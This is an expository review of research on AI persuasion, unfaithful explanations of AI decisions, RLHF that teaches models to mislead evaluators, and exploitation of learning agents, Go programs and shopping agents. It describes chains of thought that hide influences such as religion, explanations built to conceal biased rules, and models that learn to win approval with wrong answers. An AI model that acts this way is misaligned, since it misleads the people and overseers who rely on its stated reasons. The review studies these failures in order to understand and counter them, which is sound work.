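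None of these experiments gave people fixed facts and varied only the AI's interpretation of them. Researchers could do this with Barron and Fries's ten-year company records. All participants would see the same record and the same claim about the current chief executive. Some would read an explanation that a language model wrote using only the record, and others would read one written by a person. If the AI's advantage comes only from supplying more information, the advantage should disappear. If the AI is also better at finding interpretations that fit the record, some of the advantage should remain, especially for noisy records that allow many interpretations.

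### How much personalisation adds

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising the argument. First, they told some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Second, they trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age, ideology and party. Third, they had a separate model use this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

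These results make it unlikely that a chatbot gains much from a file of personal details in an ordinary political argument. They don't show that private tailoring is useless, because a chatbot without the file can still adapt to what the person says. The comparison therefore measures how much the extra information adds to what the chatbot can learn from the conversation.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, privacy matters most when two people need incompatible explanations, as Pat and Oscar did. The personalisation experiments didn't test this. Researchers could ask an AI system to sell the same fund to clients with different beliefs and check whether its explanations of the fund's record contradict each other. They could then show each client the explanation meant for the other. The theory predicts that the AI would lose some sales.

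### Correcting false beliefs

The same methods can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites research in which AI persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs and research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. The researchers told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence.

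In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers the *Science* and *Nature* results good news. If facts and arguments persuade people better than psychological tricks do, persuaders whose claims are true should have an advantage. He also expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, and points out that people persuaded by one chatbot will probably hear from the other side too.

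The 2026 experiments give some reason to doubt Stafford's first two points. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People may still learn to distrust a model after others expose its errors, but they didn't seem to notice the errors on their own. The third point is more plausible for an election campaign than for a private sales conversation.

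Still, AI makes explanations easier to produce, which could help honest advisers more than dishonest ones in some situations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's vaccine sceptic, for example, may have heard only one version of the case for vaccines. A chatbot could give him several accurate explanations until one made sense. Whether AI improves beliefs overall will depend partly on what it replaces. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

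### Warnings, labels and limits on AI

Telling people they are about to hear a persuasive message doesn't make them immune to it. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew, as Nature Asia notes, that the AI would try to persuade them, and they still changed their views. Since all of them knew, the experiments can't show how much the knowledge protected them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their effect.

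The study of economic misconceptions found that suspecting the AI of political bias makes people harder to persuade. But the AI in that study was arguing for the experts' view, so the suspicion helped preserve people's mistakes, as it can for Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sceptical receiver.

In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better at resisting deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. People who thought they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Training people to spot invalid arguments might help with some explanations, but a persuader could respond by inventing facts that would support the conclusion if they were true.

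Fact-checking might help with invented facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims for their own analysis rather than to warn participants. Their results therefore don't show whether seeing corrections during the conversation would have reduced persuasion. A second AI system could supply corrections quickly, but it would need to be reliable, because Danry and colleagues' participants often believed an AI that misjudged the headlines it was supposed to check.

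Limiting the AI to human speed and message length reduced its influence by 4.2 points, the clearest protective effect. A regulator could impose such a limit on political chatbots without having to decide which claims are true. However, the limit would probably weaken accurate corrections too, and it would do nothing about a persuader who needs only one short explanation that fits the facts people already have.

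## When an AI system explains its own decisions misleadingly

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans and turns down a customer, who asks why. The system may combine thousands of numbers, so any reason she can understand will be a simple model of a complicated process. She knows only that the answer was no, and many explanations fit that. She also can't look up how the system reached its decision, as she could look up a chatbot's claims about politics.

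### Matching the decisions without explaining them

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which an explanation correctly predicts the system's decision. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes what produced those decisions. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), for example, uses "faithfulness" for a score that measures agreement with a system's outputs.

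Here is an invented example. A lender's system rejects everyone born abroad and approves everyone else. The lender tells the public that the system rejects people with a short credit history. Immigrants usually have short credit histories, so 1,000 applicants might look like this:

| | Short credit history | Long credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 190 (all rejected) | 10 (all rejected) |
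| Born in the country | 10 (all approved) | 790 (all approved) |

The lender's explanation correctly predicts 190 + 790 = 980 of the 1,000 decisions, so its fidelity is 98%. But it isn't faithful, because credit history plays no part in the decisions. An immigrant who believed it might spend years building a credit history, apply again and get the same answer.

The explanation fails only for the 20 people whose credit history is unusual for their place of birth. If there were no such people, its fidelity would be 100%. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that this can happen whenever an acceptable fact and an objectionable one always go together. Past decisions, however many, would then not reveal that the explanation was misleading. Someone would have to submit an application in which only the place of birth had changed.

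### Leaving out the objectionable reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations make people trust a system they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which facts a system should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, the researchers then built a system that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

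Next, they had a program search for short sets of if-then rules that matched the system's decisions, while controlling which facts the rules could mention. Each of 41 students saw either the system's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it:

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
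|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the system's decisions about equally well, so checking fidelity would not have protected the students. They mostly relied on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, as their written reasons confirm. They did this despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. The program worked much like Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader, who searches the models that fit well enough for the one that leads to the conclusion she wants.

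Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The researchers set out to mislead, so the experiment shows that this kind of manipulation can work but not how common it is. Six other students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the system treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the system.

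Explanations can also be wrong when nobody intends to mislead. LIME, a widely used method, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour in similar cases. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used LIME's explanations alone to predict the decisions of credit systems, and found false positive rates of 19.8% on one dataset and 15.7% on another. Even a simple model that closely matches a system's outputs can miss part of what makes the system accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that some such approximations to neural networks predicted real outcomes less well than the networks did.

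### The reasons language models give

A language model can write an explanation of its own decisions. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. This text reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it may omit something that influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on which of the 12 models was tested. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they recognise, but final answers are shorter and leave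 out many things. The exact rates are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Hints may be an unusually hard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. When the model doesn't need it, the text can continue long after the answer is settled. A hint gives the answer away, so it probably creates more cases where the model doesn't need its chain of thought than ordinary use does.

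Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models don't mention when explaining more realistic decisions. They gave seven language models pairs of loan, job and university applications that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair of loan applications, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one application on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

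A single pair like this proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The average is better evidence. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and seldom gave gender as a reason.

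These effects are small, and some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. Another language model judged whether the reasoning cited each factor, and in a check it agreed with human judges 84% of the time. But when Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on a model they had instructed to secretly favour certain applicants, it detected 85% of the hidden preferences.

Stated reasons can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next decision. For example, a language model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations eliminated between 11%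 and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

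These findings are compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' results, because an explanation based on debt can predict most loan decisions even if religion changes a few in every hundred. How well an explanation predicts decisions is also closer to a measure of fidelity than of faithfulness. The lender's story about credit history would help an observer predict most new decisions, and would fail only for applicants whose credit history was unusual for their place of birth. Such combinations may be rare in the real datasets from which Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases.

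*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, suggests training models so that their decisions on altered inputs match their stated reasons. Its test alters the factors cited as decisive in the chain of thought. This could catch a model that cites debt as a reason but ignores it when deciding, but might miss one that relies on religion without mentioning it.

### Training that rewards approval

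Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate answers, a second system called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong answers that come with a plain argument and 65% of those that come with an invented statistic. Training will then produce more invented statistics, even if neither the developer nor the model aims to deceive. The healers in Spiegler's market can likewise find the most profitable price by trial and error while believing in their cures.

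Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten programming students had ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators could earn more by judging correctly. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved their work more often:

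| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' arguments contradicted themselves less often, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

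Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly, so its main way to raise its score was to sound right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the setting that used the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

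Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passages from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. They added that cutting texts short is common in training software. The point about evaluators is reasonable, since people often rate answers they can't check, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. The results from human evaluators still show that people can approve more wrong answers after this kind of training, but those results are a poor guide to how often standard training has that effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users.

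Looking for an intention to deceive could miss this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Other kinds of misleading explanations may not involve concealment either. In Mayne and colleagues' study of income predictions, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race and sex made no difference. That looks more like trouble describing a complicated judgement than an attempt to hide a bias.

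### Whether imperfect explanations still help

One defense of these explanations is that they can help users decide when to rely on an AI, even if they aren't faithful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports this view. Its participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations by a language model got 72.5% right. The explanations made people more likely to accept correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and to recover from wrong ones (47.5% versus 27.5%).

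*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which high school graduates, 25 in each group, judged AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half of the AI answers were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
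|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that chains of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that chains of thought, like one-sided arguments, persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Showing both sides looks like the best protection against wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

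When asked, participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. But a different language model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI answered, so they could not have been a record of how the AI reached its answer.

Sources and similar cases, which give people something to check an AI's answer against, may work better than an argument. Palod and colleagues cite research by Kim and coauthors in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and coauthors in which showing people similar cases improved their performance, but highlighting the features behind the AI's prediction did not.

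All of these experiments measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. For an exam question, a valid argument is useful even if the AI reached its answer some other way. But a rejected loan applicant needs to know why she was rejected, and a sensible rule about credit history may have had nothing to do with it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who relies on a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The applicant can't rerun the bank's system with a different place of birth, but the bank can, and a regulator could require it to.

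## AI agents as the party that is exploited

Unlike the rejected loan applicant, a company that deals with an AI agent every day can often test how the agent reacts and may learn to predict its mistakes. The agent might learn by a predictable rule, have a wrong model of the other side, or accept whatever account of the situation someone gives it.

### A buyer that relies on its past results

Software that bids in repeated auctions has to learn from experience which bids pay off. One standard measure of how well it learns is *regret*:

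regret = (total payoff from the best single option, used in every round) − (total payoff the software actually got)

A *no-regret* algorithm has regret per round that shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the other side does. A common example, exponential weights, gives each option a weight that grows with the payoffs it would have earned so far, and picks options at random in proportion to their weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, gives a formula which implies that with two options and 10,000 rounds, the average regret of exponential weights is below 2% of the range of possible payoffs.

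Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can exploit the software despite this guarantee. In their main example, converted here into dollars and 1,200 rounds, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter, but the seller can't tell what it is worth in a given round. The most she can earn with a fixed price is $30,000, for instance by charging $25 every time.

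Instead, she lets the software bid either nothing or $100, and reveals the price only after the bid. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs $100 after that. The software keeps a separate record for each value of the item. When the item is worth $50, each purchase gains $50 in the first half and loses $50 in the second, so the running total stays positive until the very end and the software keeps buying. When the item is worth $25, each purchase gains only $25 in the first half and loses $75 after that, so the total reaches zero around round 800 and the software stops.

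| Value of item | Rounds | Paid at fixed $25 | Buyer's gain | Paid under free-then-$100 | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 600 | $15,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $50 | 300 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $100 | 300 | $7,500 | $22,500 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |

The seller earned a third more and the buyer's gain halved, yet the buyer's bidding software had almost no regret. When the item was worth $50, the software gained nothing, and it would also have gained nothing by never bidding or by always bidding. Bidding for 600 rounds and then stopping would have been much better, but regret compares the result only with using the same option in every round.

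Braverman and colleagues prove that by offering more bids, the seller can collect almost the full $60,000 that the items are worth to the buyer. This holds for any *mean-based* algorithm, one that rarely picks an option whose past total is well below the best. Exponential weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based.

Braverman and colleagues point out that the software has no way to determine whether the high prices are an anomaly or will last, so it is not obvious that it should stop overpaying. Relying only on the latest price could be even worse. If free rounds and $100 rounds alternated, the software would bid after every free round and refuse after every expensive one, so it would pay $100 for everything it bought and miss every free item.

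The software's records are accurate, and the seller has not told it a story. But it acts as if each option had a stable payoff, and that model is misspecified because the seller plans to change her terms. A receiver who chose models by fit and was willing to believe that conditions had changed after round 600 would quickly notice the problem, though the same willingness made the startup investor easy to mislead.

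### Learning rules that resist

A simple precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth. In the example, this caps the seller's revenue at about $35,000, which she can still earn by accepting only bids of $50 for the first 400 rounds and then also accepting $25. When the item is worth $100, the software keeps bidding $50 even after the lower bid becomes available, because bidding $50 has worked well so far.

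Braverman and colleagues also describe an algorithm that removes the seller's advantage. For each value the item can have, it compares what it earned with what it would have earned by bidding as it did at lower values. When the item is worth $50, this comparison would show that it would have earned more by stopping when it did for $25 items. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge a fixed price.

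Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to repeated games in general. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the other party could earn per round by committing openly to one policy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Under mild conditions, the other party can get about this much from any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based one, it can sometimes get more. The table is a version of their example, with the other party's payoff first and the learner's second:

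| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Other party plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is zero, but suppose the other party plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50 points, Right nothing and Middle −500. The learner therefore starts the second half on Left and switches to Right about 50 rounds later, when Left's total has fallen to zero. Middle is the best choice in every round of the second half, but its total takes all 500 rounds to recover from −500. The learner therefore stays on Right for about 450 rounds, and the other party earns 2 points in each, or about 900 in total.

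The learner finishes with no regret, since no single option would have earned it more than zero. But it has high *swap regret*, which is what it could have gained by replacing one option with another in every round where it played the first. Playing Middle instead of Right would have earned it 450 points. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret algorithm in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds when it plays Right. From that record, it would soon learn that Middle was better, and the other party loses 2 points whenever the learner plays Middle.

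Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. The same is true of any no-regret learner if it has only two options or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The bidding software also had two options, but the seller profited because the item's value to the software varied. If that value had always been $50, she would have earned $60,000 from either the free-then-$100 scheme or a fixed price of $50. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), every no-regret algorithm that resists manipulation must also avoid swap regret. Designers can add this protection by using a standard method to convert a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

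The protection may take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, restated in money, the learner can make a choice that costs it a cent and gives the other party a dollar. The Stackelberg value is zero, but a learner whose regret still averages half a cent a round could be giving the other party 50 cents a round. Hartline also notes that games with private information, such as a buyer's value for an item, require a stronger condition than no swap regret.

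Protecting several learners at once is harder. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, imagine a marketplace whose owner deals with many sellers' pricing algorithms. Even if each algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. The researchers designed algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, even if the sellers don't know what the owner wants. But these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers prove that, under a standard computer science assumption, no fast alternative works in every game.

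The exploiter also faces a computational limit. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves, under a similar assumption, that no fast method can always find a nearly optimal plan against a mean-based learner, even if the exploiter knows the learner's rule exactly. But like Wojtowicz's result about choosing facts, this concerns the hardest cases, and a simple plan can still be profitable, as it was for the seller in the auction, who used just two prices.

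These theorems don't show how often anyone exploits bidding software. Braverman and colleagues cite a study by Nekipelov and coauthors in which most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the theory relevant to real auctions, but it doesn't show that the bidders' algorithms were mean-based or that Bing exploited them.

### Go programs that expected opponents like themselves

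KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. When it looks ahead, it assumes its opponent will choose moves as it would. This works well against opponents who play similarly, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that played differently. These programs practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how it would respond in any position. One of them won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

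Human amateurs could beat the opponent, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions where KataGo misjudged whether a large group of its own stones was safe. More search helped KataGo only partly. It still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several of the strongest programs.

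Go is a zero-sum game, so in principle a no-regret learner would eventually stop losing more than it had to. But KataGo wasn't learning during these games, so a mistake that lost one game could lose the next thousand as well.

KataGo's error was partly that it misread the board. Its opponent in self-play probably misread such positions too and so rarely punished the mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also consider self-play a likely cause. They built a strong program on a different type of neural network, and it had the same weakness, so KataGo's network design doesn't explain the error.

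They tested two kinds of extra training as defences:

| Defence | Known attacks | Newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Practise positions from the known attack | The original opponent never won | Won 92% of games after retraining |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | Earlier opponents won only a few per cent | One won 81% and another 90% |

The new opponents needed between 5% and 26% as much computing power as the programs they beat. When the program in the second row searched much more, the 90% figure fell to 42%. KataGo's developers kept adding examples of new attacks to its training, but Tseng and colleagues still trained an opponent that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched heavily.

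The defended programs seem to have learned particular positions, rather than the general lesson that amateurs pick up easily. The attacker also had the advantage that it could train against the finished defence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader has a similar advantage when she chooses her model after seeing the data. A developer who tests a defence only against old attacks will therefore overestimate how well it works. Keeping the program private offers limited protection, since Wang and colleagues found that opponents trained against KataGo also won games against other strong programs.

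### Product descriptions and shopping agents

When a language model shops for someone, it reads text written by sellers, which can influence its choice even if the sellers don't intend it to. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They define a *mecha-nudge* as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people.

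They had GPT-5 mini decide whether to select or pass on each listing, then trained a second model to predict those decisions from the text. They measured influence by how much the text improved the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 scored 0.645, and later ones scored 0.143 higher. Roughly speaking, the probability that the second model assigned to the actual decision rose from 78% to 86%.

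AI-assisted writing doesn't seem to explain the increase. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, the score rose by only 0.018. The score didn't rise noticeably in drug descriptions, which follow standard templates. For Etsy listings, it jumped after ChatGPT's release, drifted down, and climbed again after October 2024, when ChatGPT became able to browse live listings. In a separate study with human participants, the newer listings were no more informative than the old ones (0.015 bits lower, within the margin of error). That study relied on participants' own estimates of how predictable their choices were, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the other one.

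A more predictable decision isn't necessarily better for the seller. The word "junk" made decisions easier to predict because it made rejection more likely, while many positive words made them harder to predict. A clear, honest description would also raise the score. Frey and Ethayarajh found that, among newer listings, each additional bit in the score went with 82% more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales. The figure fell to 15.5% after they allowed for the seller and the listing's age, and at that rate an increase of 0.143 bits goes with only about 2% more reviews. The data can't show that the wording caused those sales or that sellers had AI agents in mind. They suggest that listings have changed in ways that matter to machines, but they don't show that anyone has exploited a shopping agent.

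Experiments that vary only how the options are presented are better evidence of a weakness. Frey and Ethayarajh cite research by Cherep and coauthors in which language-model agents responded more strongly than people did to nudges designed for people. Copying human habits exactly would not explain the stronger response, and studies of human shoppers may understate how easy agents are to influence.

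Cheng and You trained a persuader against one language model, and it also became better at influencing others, much as opponents trained against KataGo also won games against other Go programs. But when 45 people reviewed 149 conversations from the same set-up with an untrained persuader, they generally found that the receiving model had changed its beliefs in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Some of the trained persuader's success may therefore have come from giving good reasons.

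### Whether human selection rules describe machines

Bidding software and Go programs choose bids and moves rather than explanations, but a language model can read two explanations and adopt one. Studies by Frey and Ethayarajh and by Cheng and You tested whether text influenced a model's decisions, but neither pair gave the model rival explanations of the same data. Their results therefore don't show whether a model prefers the best-fitting explanation, the latest one or the most confident one.

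Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit on persuasion follows from Bayes' rule, so it applies to any receiver, human or machine, that adopts the better-fitting model and updates correctly. But a persuader with a copy of the machine has an extra advantage, because she can privately test thousands of explanations on the copy until one works. A broker who tried this on a human client such as Pat would soon lose the client.

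Aina and Schneider's two robots would be a good way to test which rule a language model follows. After a purple ball is drawn, a model that adopted the description that best fit the ball would put the chance of bag A at 83%, while one that weighed both robots correctly would answer 60%. A model that relied on the last description it read would answer only 25% when Robot 1's description came second. Researchers could test the effect of confidence by having an adviser insist, without giving a reason, that Robot 1 filled the bags.

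A language model might recognise this as a textbook problem and calculate the right answer, but use a cruder rule when shopping. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a realistic task, such as choosing a supplier from a delivery record that two salespeople explain differently. They would keep the record the same and separately vary the order of the explanations, how confidently each is stated, and how well each fits the record.
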